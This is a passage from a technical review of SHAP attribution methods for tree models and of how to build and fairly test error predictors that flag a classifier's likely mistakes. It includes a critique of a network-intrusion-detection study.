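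The path-dependent rule can also give different attributions for trees that compute the same function, a weakness that Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. If the tree split on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ on both sides, every input would get the same output as before. With the same training rows, the path-dependent attributions for (1, 1) would still change from 4.2 and 4.2 to 6.77 and 1.63, while the interventional attributions would stay at 5.6 and 2.8.

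| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_1$ first | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_2$ first | 6.77 | 1.63 |
| Interventional, 100 background rows | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| True conditional expectation | 5.37 | 3.03 |
| Saabas method, tree splits on $x_1$ first | 2.4 | 6.0 |

The last row shows the Saabas method, a common approximation that credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split on the input's path. It therefore uses a single order of features instead of averaging over all orders. Lundberg and colleagues show that it gives too little credit to splits near the root. Every row of the table adds up to 8.4, so a user cannot identify the method by checking that the attributions sum to the score.

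Both value functions have drawbacks. The interventional rule combines values from two rows, which can produce inputs that never occur, such as a pensioner's age with a student's income. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses the path-dependent rule partly for this reason. But interventional attributions depend only on the function and the background rows, so unlike path-dependent ones, they don't change with an arbitrary choice of split order.

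Either kind of attribution may help an error predictor. A path-dependent attribution depends on how many training rows reached each part of the tree, so it might carry some information about how well the training data cover an input. Testing both kinds takes little compute and would show whether this helps.

Independent Tree SHAP also has a different running time, on the order of $TRL$ operations for $R$ background rows, so $R$ replaces the factor $D^2$. With trees of depth 6 and the 200 background rows that Lundberg and colleagues used, the factor is 200 instead of 36.

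### Faster algorithms and rounding errors

Large datasets and deep trees can still make TreeSHAP slow, and almost all of the later work speeds up the path-dependent version. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) gives two variants. The first is 1.5 times as fast as TreeSHAP and uses the same amount of memory. The second does some of the slow steps in advance and is 2.5 times as fast, with slightly more memory. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, the second variant reduces the computation per prediction to the order of $TLD$, but the computation done in advance grows exponentially with depth, which makes the variant impractical for deep trees.

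*Linear TreeShap* (2022) treats the running totals as the coefficients of a polynomial. Adding a feature to the path multiplies the polynomial by a simple factor, and removing a feature divides by that factor. The algorithm adds up the polynomials of many leaves before it removes a feature, so it doesn't repeat the removal at every leaf. It stores each polynomial as its values at a fixed set of points, where multiplication and division take $D$ steps instead of $D \log D$. The running time falls to the order of $TLD$. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed TreeSHAP and Linear TreeSHAP on five text-classification datasets. TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction, and Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87.

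Linear TreeSHAP's speed comes with a loss of accuracy. Recovering the attributions from the stored values requires inverting a matrix, which magnifies rounding errors. The matrix's condition number, which measures this magnification, grows exponentially with depth, and Li and colleagues found that it exceeds 100,000 at a depth of 20. In their tests, the error of Linear TreeSHAP was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, which has computational complexity of the same order.

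The original TreeSHAP also accumulates rounding errors on long paths, because UNWIND subtracts one number from another at each step and uses the result in the next. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) tested a synthetic tree whose correct Shapley values are known. At a depth of about 50, the errors were around 1 and swamped the results. Trees of ordinary size had milder problems. On a model of national health survey data, different implementations put the ten most important features in different orders. The paper recommends Banzhaf values instead, which give every subset the same weight and are easier to compute accurately, but generally don't add up to the model's score.

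Li and colleagues and Wettenstein and colleagues avoid the subtraction with a different formula for the Shapley value. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the expected effect of adding it, averaged over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 E_p\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]\,dp.$$

For a single leaf, the expected effect is a product with one factor per feature on the path. In the worked tree, the leaf with value 10 contributes $10 \times 0.6 \times [0.25(1-p) + p]$ to $x_1$. This equals 3.75 at $p = 0.5$, and because the expression is linear in $p$, 3.75 is also its average, which matches the TreeSHAP result. With more features on the path, the line becomes a curve, but a standard technique, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, gives the exact average from a few chosen values of $p$. It needs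 only half as many values as there are distinct features on the path.

Wettenstein and colleagues use eight values of $p$ at any tree depth. This gives exact results for paths with up to 16 distinct features, and for paths with more, the error is too small to matter for the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost returns. On image data, with trees grown to a depth of 52, TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32, while their Quadrature-TreeSHAP stayed accurate. It also ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on the 12 XGBoost models they tested. For a census dataset and a model of 1,000 trees with a depth of 16, it cut the time to explain 1,000 predictions from 7.8 seconds to 1.3.

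| Algorithm | Order of cost per prediction | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | $TLD^2$ | Unstable beyond a depth of about 32 |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | $TLD$ | Preparation grows exponentially with depth |
| Linear TreeSHAP | $TLD$ | Loses accuracy on deep trees |
| TreeGrad-Shap | $TLD$ | Slower than a fixed number of points on deep trees |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | $TL$ | Path-dependent values only |
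| Independent Tree SHAP | $TRL$ | Cost grows with the number of background rows |

These problems rarely affect boosted trees, which are usually shallow. They matter more for random forests, whose trees often grow until each leaf contains a single class. A simple test is to add the base value and the attributions for each prediction and find the largest difference from the model's output. *QuadraSHAP* treats a difference above $10^{-4}$ as a failure. Attributions can pass this test and still be wrong, because their errors can cancel in the sum.

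The same algorithms can compute SHAP interaction values, which split each attribution into the feature's own effect and its share of the interaction with each other feature. These values could help an error predictor if a classifier's errors lie in particular combinations of features, but 30 features have 465 distinct values, including the 30 main effects, which is a lot to learn from a few hundred errors. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle, since Quadrature-TreeSHAP computed the values 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU.

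### What the libraries compute by default

XGBoost returns path-dependent attributions of the raw score when the user sets `pred_contribs=True`. Since version 3.3.0, it has computed them with Quadrature-TreeSHAP. The release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, list numerical stability and speed as the reasons. The option `approx_contribs` should stay off because it replaces the exact values with an approximation.

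According to *predict.xgb.Booster.Rd*, an R manual page from an older version of XGBoost, the library weights branches by the hessian, the second derivative of the training loss, rather than by the number of rows as in the worked example. In two-class problems with the usual loss, the hessian of a row is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability for the row just before the tree was added. A row with a probability of 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.99. As a result, the base value is not the plain average of the raw scores over the training data, and uncertain rows influence it most.

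According to the documentation of the Python library shap, its `TreeExplainer` uses the interventional rule if it receives background data and the path-dependent rule if it doesn't. This has been the default since version 0.47. In the worked example, adding only a background dataset to the call would change the attributions from 4.2 and 4.2 to 5.6 and 2.8. For XGBoost models without background data, shap calls XGBoost's own implementation, so the two libraries agree.

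Both libraries explain the raw score by default. With two classes, that score is the log-odds for some models, but for scikit-learn's random forests it is already a probability, because each tree outputs a probability and the forest averages them.

Shap can also explain a boosted model's probabilities, but only with the interventional rule, and the results are approximate. Lundberg and colleagues write that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values for a nonlinear transformation such as log-odds to probability. Their algorithm computes raw-score attributions against one background row at a time, rescales them to match the difference in probability, and averages the results. In the credit model of the first section, the applicant's attributions for late payments and high debt were 1.75 and 1.25 on the raw scale. On the probability scale, rescaling gives 0.315 and 0.236, while the exact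 Shapley values are 0.313 and 0.238.

The difference is small there, but the choice of scale can matter more. Raising the raw score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the probability, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. Probability attributions therefore shrink the evidence behind very confident predictions, where the classifier's own output helps an error predictor least. The raw score is the better starting point for that reason, and its attributions are exact.

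Exact computation removes the error from sampling subsets, but you still have to choose the value function, the scale to explain and the background rows. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of the background by explaining one input of one model with four background datasets, which give attributions that point in different directions. In the worked tree, using only the 40 rows with $x_1 = 1$ as the background would give $x_1$ an attribution of 0.

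SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. In the worked tree, drawing 100 rows at random from a large population with the same proportions would give the attribution of $x_1$ a standard error of 0.47, compared with 0.15 for 1,000 rows. This sampling error differs from Kernel SHAP's because a fixed background compares all predictions with the same rows, so the error predictor learns from attributions with a consistent reference point. The same background rows, value function and scale must then apply when the error predictor is in use. If an analyst trained it on XGBoost's own attributions and later computed them in shap with background data, the attributions would have a different meaning, but the sum check would still pass.

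## Building and testing the error predictor

An error predictor learns from rows where the analyst knows which predictions were wrong. The running example is a boosted-tree classifier with 12 features and 15 classes, the same numbers as in the intrusion-detection model of Tran and colleagues. The analyst has 10,000 labelled rows that the classifier did not train on, and the classifier gets 300 of them wrong.

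### Rows the classifier did not train on

The classifier's own training rows also have labels, but it makes far fewer mistakes on them than on new rows because it was fitted to them. If the example classifier is 99.9% accurate on its training data, 10,000 training rows contain 10 errors, compared with 300 in the same number of new rows. Those few errors are a poor sample, because many of them may be mislabelled rows that the classifier failed to memorise. A decision tree grown until every leaf contains a single class makes no training errors, so every error label $z$ is 0 and the error predictor has nothing to learn.

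Using the base model's training rows also distorts the error predictor's inputs. Each row's label helped set the leaf values used to compute its own score, so the model gives the row's true class too high a probability. The attributions add up to that score and are off in the same direction. An error predictor trained on these rows learns from confidence levels that new rows reach less often.

Lahoti and colleagues train their error predictor on the base classifier's training data, and it beat the classifiers' confidence scores in most of their tests. This makes sense when the classifier is too simple for its task. In one of their examples, a linear classifier fitted to two concentric circles makes the same mistakes on training rows as on new ones. Boosted trees usually fit their training data much more closely.

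The simplest safe method is to hold out some labelled rows from the start, though this weakens the base classifier. Chen and colleagues divided 50,000 training images into 30,000 for the base classifier, 10,000 for the error predictor and 10,000 for tuning, and kept the usual 10,000 test images for the final evaluation. Their base classifier reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the same design trained on the standard split.

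Out-of-fold prediction mostly avoids this problem when labels are scarce. The analyst divides the rows into, for example, five folds, trains the classifier on four of them, and computes predictions and attributions for the fifth. After five rounds, every row has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. Houston and Cosma (2023), in *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, do this with features that describe how hard a case is, such as how mixed the classes of its nearest neighbours are. Each row's error label and extra features come from the round that left it out. The analyst then uses an outer set of folds to test the finished error predictor on rows that neither model has used.

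The same rule applies to every other step that learns from data. Tran and colleagues got their 12 features from a neural network that compresses network packets. They trained this network on half of the data and split the other half between training and testing XGBoost. Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, also adapts the classifier to that set, so the error predictor should not use the validation rows either.

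### Choosing the inputs

A sensible starting set of inputs is the 12 original features, the predicted class, the 15 class probabilities and the gap between the top two probabilities. Sorting the probabilities from highest to lowest helps when errors are few, because the error predictor can learn a single pattern, such as "the top two are close", instead of a separate one for every pair of classes. Sorted probabilities no longer show which class was predicted, so the predicted class needs its own column.

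For multiclass models, this set should also include the raw score of the predicted class. The probabilities alone do not determine that score, so if the ordinary inputs omit it, attributions could seem useful only because they supply it.

The predicted class's attributions add 12 columns, plus one for the base value, while the attributions for all classes add 180. A compromise is to include attributions for only the predicted class and the runner-up, in that order, which adds 24 columns. Chen and colleagues do something similar with signals from the layers of a neural network. They order the class scores from every layer by the final layer's probabilities, so each column always refers to the same rank.

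Another way to save columns is to add attributions together. Ye and Durrett work with text, where the inputs vary in length and a column for each word would be meaningless. They assign each word to one or more groups, such as proper nouns in the question, and add up the attributions in each group:

$$u_g = \sum_{i \in g} \phi_i.$$

In tabular data, a group might contain the late payments from each of the past twelve months. These columns correlate strongly, so the division of credit among them is partly arbitrary, and the group total should be steadier. But attributions of +3 and −2.5 in the same group sum to +0.5, which looks like weak evidence rather than conflicting evidence. Keeping separate totals for positive and negative attributions preserves the conflict but adds one column per group.

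### Choosing the learner

With only a few hundred errors to train on, the error predictor has to be a simple model. Ye and Durrett used a random forest. Chen and colleagues tried boosted trees and logistic regression on a network's internal signals. On clean data, logistic regression reached an AUROC of only 0.88, below both boosted trees and the highest predicted probability alone, and the researchers could not find out why. With noisy labels, it nearly matched boosted trees. Two-layer neural networks performed about the same as boosted trees.

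An error predictor can do worse than the classifier's own confidence because it has to relearn that confidence is informative. One remedy is to have it learn only a correction to that confidence. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) give correct predictions a target of 1 and wrong ones 0, then subtract the highest class probability. If that probability is 0.9, the residual is 0.1 for a correct prediction and −0.9 for a wrong one. A Gaussian process predicts the residual from the original features and the class probabilities, and they add the result back to the highest probability. If the model finds no pattern, its correction is roughly constant, which keeps the original ranking. Boosted trees can do the same by starting from the log-odds of the classifier's confidence instead of a constant.

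### Rare errors and subsampling

Errors make up 3% of the example rows. Tran and colleagues handle this imbalance by keeping every error and five times as many correct predictions, chosen at random. In the example, this leaves 300 errors and 1,500 correct predictions. An 80/20 split then gives 240 errors and 1,200 correct predictions for training, and 60 and 300 for testing.

Whether subsampling improves the ranking is uncertain. It throws away 8,200 correct rows here, which makes the estimates noisier. It also changes the probabilities that the model has to estimate, and Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, show that this can help. If $p$ is a row's real chance of error and $\beta$ the share of correct rows kept, subsampling multiplies small differences in $p$ by

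$$\frac{\beta}{(p + \beta(1-p))^2}.$$

The ranking improves if this factor is larger than the increase in the standard deviation of the estimates. In the example, $\beta$ is 1,500/9,700, or 0.155. At $p = 0.03$ the factor is 4.8, so the ranking can improve even if the estimates become much noisier. The factor falls to 1 at $p = 0.28$ and to 0.46 at $p = 0.5$. Subsampling therefore harms the ranking of the riskiest rows, which a reviewer would check first.

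In a simulation with 5% positive cases, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used subsampling to balance the classes completely. For the 89% of test points that met their condition, the rank correlation between the estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. But their theory assumes that the noise in the estimates is equally large at low and high probabilities. Subsampling shifts every row's log-odds by the same amount, so if the noise is constant on that scale, it discards data without any benefit. Training on all 10,000 rows takes little time, and the analyst can tune the share of correct rows.

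### From the output back to a real chance of error

After subsampling, the error predictor's output is too high. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let $s = 1$ mark the rows that remain. Every error remains, and each correct row remains with probability $\beta$ regardless of its features. For a row with a real chance of error $p$, the chance of error among the remaining rows is

$$q = \frac{P(s=1 \mid z=1)\,p}{P(s=1 \mid z=1)\,p + P(s=1 \mid z=0)\,(1-p)} = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}.$$

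Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\beta q}{\beta q + 1 - q}.$$

The same result is easier to remember in odds: $p/(1-p) = \beta \cdot q/(1-q)$. An output of 0.50 means odds of 1 in the subsampled data, so the real odds are 0.155 and the real chance of error is about 13%.

| Error predictor's output | Real chance of error |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.7% |
| 0.17 | 3.0% |
| 0.30 | 6.2% |
| 0.50 | 13.4% |
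| 0.80 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 58% |

The second row is a check on the formula. Errors make up 300 of the 1,800 remaining rows, or 0.17, and the formula turns this back into the original 3%. A prediction is more likely to be wrong than right only when the output is above 0.87. If an undetected error costs ten times as much as a manual check, checking is worthwhile when the real chance of error is above 10%, which corresponds to an output of 0.42. An analyst who used 0.10 without the correction would check predictions with as little as a 1.7% chance of being wrong.

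The formula is exact only if the error predictor's outputs are right for the subsampled data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, study what to do when they are not. Platt scaling, a common remedy, fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's output, using data in the original proportions. They prove that this cannot correct even a perfect model if the regression's input is the output $q$ itself. The correction adds a constant, $\ln \beta$ (−1.87 in the example), to the log-odds of $q$, so the regression can make it only if its input is those log-odds. As the best general choice, they recommend a smooth curve on the log-odds, fitted with a logistic generalized additive model. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, is another flexible option. Both methods need data that includes errors,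 and that data should not come from the test set.

AUROC needs no such correction, because removing correct rows at random does not change how often an error outranks a correct prediction. Removing them does inflate precision, though. Suppose a threshold catches half of the errors and flags 5% of correct predictions. On the subsampled test set, 67% of the flags (30 of 45) are real errors. With all 1,940 correct rows from a 20% test split, 24% (30 of 127) are. Subsampling only the training rows is therefore better, because the test set keeps its original proportions.

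The threshold needs similar care. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, fit the threshold, like the detector, on data separate from the base classifier's training set. They choose the threshold that maximises the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a single number that combines the four possible outcomes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

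Here $TP$ counts the errors caught, $FP$ the false alarms, $FN$ the errors missed and $TN$ the correct predictions not flagged. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags nothing. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, Johnsen and colleagues' detector flagged 26 of 1,000 test images and had an MCC of 0.48, which implies about half of the flagged images were misclassified. Like precision, MCC depends on how rare errors are. In the example, the threshold that catches half of the errors has an MCC of 0.51 on the subsampled test set and 0.31 on the full one.

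### A ladder of comparisons

Testing whether attributions help takes four scores, each computed on the same test rows.

| Score | Inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gap score | Probability gap, no training | Shows what the classifier's output gives for free |
| Plain predictor | Original features, predicted class, sorted probabilities, gap, raw score | Shows what a second model adds without attributions |
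| Attribution predictor | Everything in the plain predictor, plus attributions | Shows the total gain from attributions |
| Shuffled control | Everything in the plain predictor, plus other rows' attributions | Shows whether the gain depends on each row's own attributions |

Comparing the attribution predictor with the plain predictor tests whether attributions improve error prediction. Ye and Durrett designed their experiments this way, with one baseline that receives every feature the full method uses except the attributions. All the models should have the same learner and the same number of tuning runs, since an attribution predictor with fifty runs can beat a plain predictor with five for reasons unrelated to attributions.

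Testing the attributions alone does not show whether they would improve a predictor that already has the classifier's probabilities. Houston and Cosma measured how strongly a row's features pointed to different classes, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in this conflict was associated with 60% to 83% higher odds of misclassification, depending on the classifier. They used a separate regression for each measure and did not include the classifier's confidence. Cases with conflicting evidence often have low confidence too, so the association could reflect information the probabilities already contain.

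The shuffled control also checks whether an improvement comes merely from adding columns. Adding 13 columns changes how a tree model trains even if they contain nothing useful, since many implementations choose columns at random for each tree. To build the control, the analyst groups rows by predicted class and gives each row the complete set of attributions from another random row in its group, keeping training and test rows separate. This preserves each column's range, the correlations among the attributions, and the information about the predicted class, but removes the link between a row and its own attributions. After retraining, the control should perform about as well as the plain predictor. If it performs as well as the attribution predictor, the attributions of individual rows contribute nothing.

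Tran and colleagues accidentally ran something close to such a control. They gave one of their error predictors the information gain of each feature, which measures how much the feature's splits improved the base classifier. These values were the same in every row, so they could not help separate errors from correct predictions. This predictor otherwise had the same information as the one with probabilities, yet on one dataset it caught 58.8% of errors at the strict threshold, while the one with probabilities caught 55.9%. Differences of about three points can therefore arise without any new information.

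A stricter control shuffles attributions only among rows that also have a similar probability gap. Each row then gets the attributions of a prediction with about the same confidence, but divided differently among the features. If the real attributions still do better, the error predictor is using how they are divided among the features. With 240 training errors, the data can support only about three or four bands of probability gap.

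If attributions mainly help small models with little data, the gain from adding them should shrink as labels accumulate. To test this, the analyst can train the predictors with and without attributions on 60, 120 and 240 errors and compare the gain at each size.

### How much of a gain is noise

With 60 test errors, an AUROC is a rough estimate. The usual formula for its standard error, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, is

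$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_e - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_e\, n_c},$$

where $A$ is the AUROC, $n_e$ the number of errors and $n_c$ the number of correct predictions. $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random errors both outrank one random correct prediction, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ the chance that one random error outranks two random correct predictions.

For an AUROC of 0.925 with 60 errors and 300 correct rows, $Q_1$ is 0.860, $Q_2$ is 0.889 and $A^2$ is 0.856. The three terms in the numerator, 0.07, 0.29 and 9.97, add up to 10.32. Dividing by 18,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.024, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.97. Tran and colleagues' predictors with attributions and with probabilities had AUROCs that differed by 0.002 or less.

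Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of test errors. Testing on all 1,940 correct rows instead of 300 of them lowers the standard error only from 0.0239 to 0.0236. Cross-validating the error predictor to test on all 300 errors lowers it to about 0.011. The share of errors caught at a strict threshold is even noisier. Each of the 60 test errors changes that share by 1.7 percentage points, and the standard error is at least 6 points when the share is near one half.

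A comparison on the same rows is much more precise than either AUROC alone, because both predictors face the same easy and hard errors. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of $r$ and the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = SE\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

Two predictors tested on separate sets of rows have $r = 0$, and the standard error of their difference is 0.034. Predictors that share most of their inputs and are tested on the same rows might have $r = 0.95$, which lowers the standard error to 0.0076. Even then, a gain of 0.01 is only 1.3 standard errors. Detecting that gain 80% of the time at the usual 5% level would take about 270 errors in the test set. Detecting a gain of 0.002 would take nearly 7,000 errors, or about 225,000 labelled rows at an error rate of 3%.

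The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without assuming a value for $r$. The analyst draws 60 errors and 300 correct rows from the test set with replacement, computes each predictor's AUROC from its existing scores on those rows, and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the gain. Both predictors must use the same draw each time, because separate draws would lose the advantage of pairing. If the data contain several rows per customer, the analyst should draw customers instead of rows, because rows from the same customer are not independent.

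The bootstrap captures only the variation from the choice of test rows, but a different training sample or random seed would also change the result. Ye and Durrett therefore repeated the whole procedure on 20 random splits and reported the mean and standard deviation of the difference from the baseline without attributions. The standard deviation shows how far the result from a single split typically falls from the mean. Dividing it by $\sqrt{20}$ would not give a valid standard error, because the splits reuse the same examples and so are not independent.

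### Accuracy at a given coverage

The owner of a classifier can use a curve of accuracy against coverage to decide how many predictions to send for review, which AUROC does not show. To draw the curve, the analyst sorts the test rows by their estimated chance of error, keeps the share $c$ (the coverage) with the lowest estimates, and computes the classifier's accuracy on those rows. The analyst repeats this for several values of $c$.

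The full test set in the example has 2,000 rows and 60 errors, so accuracy at full coverage is 97%. Suppose the plain predictor's riskiest 200 rows contain 42 of the errors. The classifier is then right on 1,782 of the remaining 1,800 rows, or 99.0%. If the attribution predictor's riskiest 200 rows contain 45 errors, accuracy rises to 99.2%. The difference is three errors, and a paired bootstrap of the two curves at 90% coverage would show how easily resampling could erase it. On a subsampled test set, accuracy at full coverage would be 83%, so the analyst must either use the original proportions or give each correct row a weight of $1/\beta$.

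If a classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, its accuracy at coverage $c$ cannot exceed $a/c$, even with a perfect error predictor, because the rows kept cannot contain more correct predictions than the classifier made. The base classifier of Totakura and Chakraborty is right on 64.08% of photographs, so its accuracy at 70% coverage can be at most 91.5%. Their error predictor reaches 91.5%, a perfect ranking to within rounding. When they combine it with the highest class probability, they report 92.5%, which is impossible, and the combined method also exceeds the maximum at 80% and 90% coverage. At least some of the published figures must be wrong, and the rest, including the small advantage over the highest class probability, are weak evidence.

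Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. Lahoti and colleagues use a version in which a human expert corrects every rejected prediction, so accuracy is measured over all rows and reaches 100% when the expert handles everything. Their summary, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for a random rejection order and 1 for a perfect one. Ye and Durrett use the area under the curve and also report performance at 25%, 50% and 75% coverage. Those coverages are too low to be useful for a classifier that is 97% accurate, because nearly any score gives almost perfect accuracy on the safest half. Predictors differ in the range from 80% to 100%, where most owners would operate.

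### Failures and how they show

If rows used to train the classifier leak into the error predictor's training set, the first sign is a low classifier error rate on that set. For example, if the classifier makes 300 errors per 10,000 fresh rows but only 60 per 10,000 rows in the set, it was probably trained on some of them. Its class probabilities will also be more extreme than on fresh data.

Leakage between the error predictor's own training and test rows is harder to spot, because the error rate looks normal. The sign is an AUROC that falls sharply on data collected later. Duplicates are a common cause. Tran and colleagues upsampled some rare attack classes, in some cases tripling them, before splitting one of their datasets. If the upsampling copied rows, the same packet could be in both halves. The affected classes had only a few dozen packets each, so the effect on the overall results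 is probably small. The analyst can look for test rows with an exact or near match in the training data and recompute the AUROC without them. Splitting by customer, device or date before any resampling prevents the problem.

With five-fold out-of-fold prediction, the attributions come from five classifiers, each with its own trees and base value. An attribution of 0.8 for income may therefore be typical in one fold and high in another, especially with path-dependent attributions, which change with the order of splits. The classifier in use is usually a sixth one, trained on all the rows, and the error predictor was not trained on its attributions.

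A direct check is to train a small model to predict a row's fold from only its attributions and base value. Because the folds are random, accuracy above chance means that these columns identify the fold. The more important test uses a separate set of rows, with attributions from the final classifier. If the AUROC is well below the out-of-fold figure, the error predictor does not transfer to that classifier. Using interventional attributions with the same background rows for every fold removes one source of variation between folds, and subtracting each fold's base value removes another. Retraining the classifier on the same rows, which a later section covers, shows how much variation remains. If there are enough labels for a single held-out set, the problem does not arise, because every attribution comes from the classifier that will be used.

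When each row contains SHAP attributions for its predicted class, the meaning of a column depends on the prediction. A positive attribution for packet size is evidence for normal traffic in one row and for an attack in another, but a logistic regression fits a single coefficient to both. A coefficient that changes sign when the analyst fits the regression separately for each predicted class indicates this problem.

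Attribution columns can also seem useful because they reveal the predicted class. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of rows as normal and is wrong on 1% of them, and labels 10% as attacks and is wrong on 21% of those, for an overall error rate of 3%. An error predictor that knows only the predicted class has an AUROC of 0.81, although it cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones within either class. Attributions often have different ranges for different predicted classes, so a tree can use them to recover the class. If the plain predictor lacks the predicted class, adding attributions will then appear to improve it greatly. Giving the plain predictor the predicted class as a column removes this false gain, and computing the AUROC separately within each predicted class shows whether attributions help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones there.

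## Results with tree models on tabular data

Tran and colleagues tested SHAP attributions on software that detects network attacks. The software turns the content of each data packet into 1,500 numbers, one per byte. A neural network compresses these to 12 features, and XGBoost uses them to label the packet as normal traffic or as one of the attacks in its training data. These features have no names like "income" or "debt", so their attributions would mean little to a human analyst, but an error predictor can still use them.

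The design comes from *Uncertainty-Quantified Neurosymbolic AI for Open Set Recognition in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), which paired it with the probability gap, entropy and an error predictor. The 2025 study by Tran and colleagues added SHAP and information gain.

Researchers compared XGBoost with two neural networks on two public datasets of network packets. CIC-IDS-2017 has about 7.6 million packets in 15 classes, and ACI-IoT-2023 has 631,486 packets in ten classes, 95% of them normal traffic. On CIC-IDS-2017, XGBoost classified 96.9% of test packets correctly, while the neural networks, which worked on the raw bytes, reached 93.4% and 93.9%. On ACI-IoT-2023, the researchers adapted the XGBoost model from CIC-IDS-2017 instead of training a new one, and it reached 98.3%, compared with 98.1% for the better neural network.

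The errors cluster in a few classes. On CIC-IDS-2017, the classifier correctly classified at least 98.5% of packets in ten of the 15 classes, but only 90.2% of normal packets, 77.0% of Heartbleed packets (an attack that exploits a bug in encryption software) and 54.8% of port scans, which probe a machine for open connections.

### Finding misclassified packets

Tran and colleagues compared two scores that need no training with three error predictors, all of which received the 12 features:

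| Score | Inputs besides the 12 features |
|---|---|
| Probability gap | Not a trained model |
| Entropy | Not a trained model |
| Probability predictor | Sorted class probabilities, probability gap |
| SHAP predictor | Predicted-class attributions |
| Gain predictor | Sorted class probabilities, information gain of each feature |

The researchers trained the predictors on packets that XGBoost had not trained on, with five correct predictions for every error. Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025) explain in a companion paper, *Neurosymbolic AI Transfer Learning Improves Network Intrusion Detection*, that the error predictor learned to call nearly every prediction certain when they used a plain split. They chose the 5:1 ratio by experiment. If they compared ratios on the test data, the choice slightly favoured the error predictors over the untrained scores, which have nothing to tune. The companion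 paper gives the same ACI-IoT-2023 figures as the main study, so it is not a replication.

| Score | CIC-IDS-2017: AUROC | CIC-IDS-2017: TP@TN=.95 | ACI-IoT-2023: AUROC | ACI-IoT-2023: TP@TN=.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 0.895 | 0.401 | 0.911 | 0.529 |
| Entropy | 0.895 | 0.400 | 0.911 | 0.529 |
| Probability predictor | 0.923 | 0.509 | 0.924 | 0.559 |
| SHAP predictor | 0.925 | 0.536 | 0.924 | 0.559 |
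| Gain predictor | 0.923 | 0.516 | 0.926 | 0.588 |

Training a second model to predict errors clearly helped on CIC-IDS-2017, where the model trained on probabilities detected 10.8 percentage points more errors than the probability gap did at the strict threshold. Replacing the probabilities with SHAP attributions made much less difference, raising AUROC by 0.002 on CIC-IDS-2017 and leaving it unchanged on ACI-IoT-2023.

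Those figures show that attributions can replace probabilities, but no predictor received both, so it is unclear how much attributions add to probabilities. The study also has no predictor trained on the 12 features alone, so it is unclear how much the probabilities or the attributions contributed. The features alone might account for most of the predictors' performance. The network that produces them is trained partly on the class labels, so they may already place a doubtful packet between two classes.

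The gain predictor's information-gain columns are constant, so it has the same information as the probability predictor. The difference between their scores therefore shows how large a meaningless difference can be. In TP@TN=.95, they differ by 0.029 on ACI-IoT-2023 and 0.007 on CIC-IDS-2017. On the same metric, the SHAP predictor beats the probability predictor by 0.027 on CIC-IDS-2017 and ties with it on ACI-IoT-2023.

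The larger of the two yardstick figures comes from a very small test set. The three rates on ACI-IoT-2023, 0.529, 0.559 and 0.588, match 18, 19 and 20 errors out of 34, or 36, 38 and 40 out of 68. No other test set with fewer than 100 errors can produce all three, and a much larger one is unlikely. The researchers had about 26,600 attack packets left after removing the attack they reserved as an unknown. They balanced these with normal packets and tested XGBoost on a quarter of the total. At 98.3% accuracy, XGBoost would make about 225 errors on that quarter, and a fifth of those, about 45, would go into the error predictor's test set. Tran and colleagues call the gain predictor's lead over the probability gap on this dataset "a significant improvement", but the lead is probably two or four packets.

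CIC-IDS-2017 is a better test because its test set contains more than 500 errors. With fewer, two rates could not be as close as 0.400 and 0.401. If the SHAP and probability predictors disagreed on 10% of those errors, the standard error of the difference between them would be at most 1.4 points. The SHAP predictor's lead of 2.7 points would then be about two standard errors or more, so it may not be due to chance in the selection of test rows.

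Even if the lead is real, it could come from the predicted class, which the attributions partly reveal and which none of the predictors received as a column. Port scans and Heartbleed packets are misclassified much more often than most other attacks in this data, so knowing the predicted class could easily add a few points.

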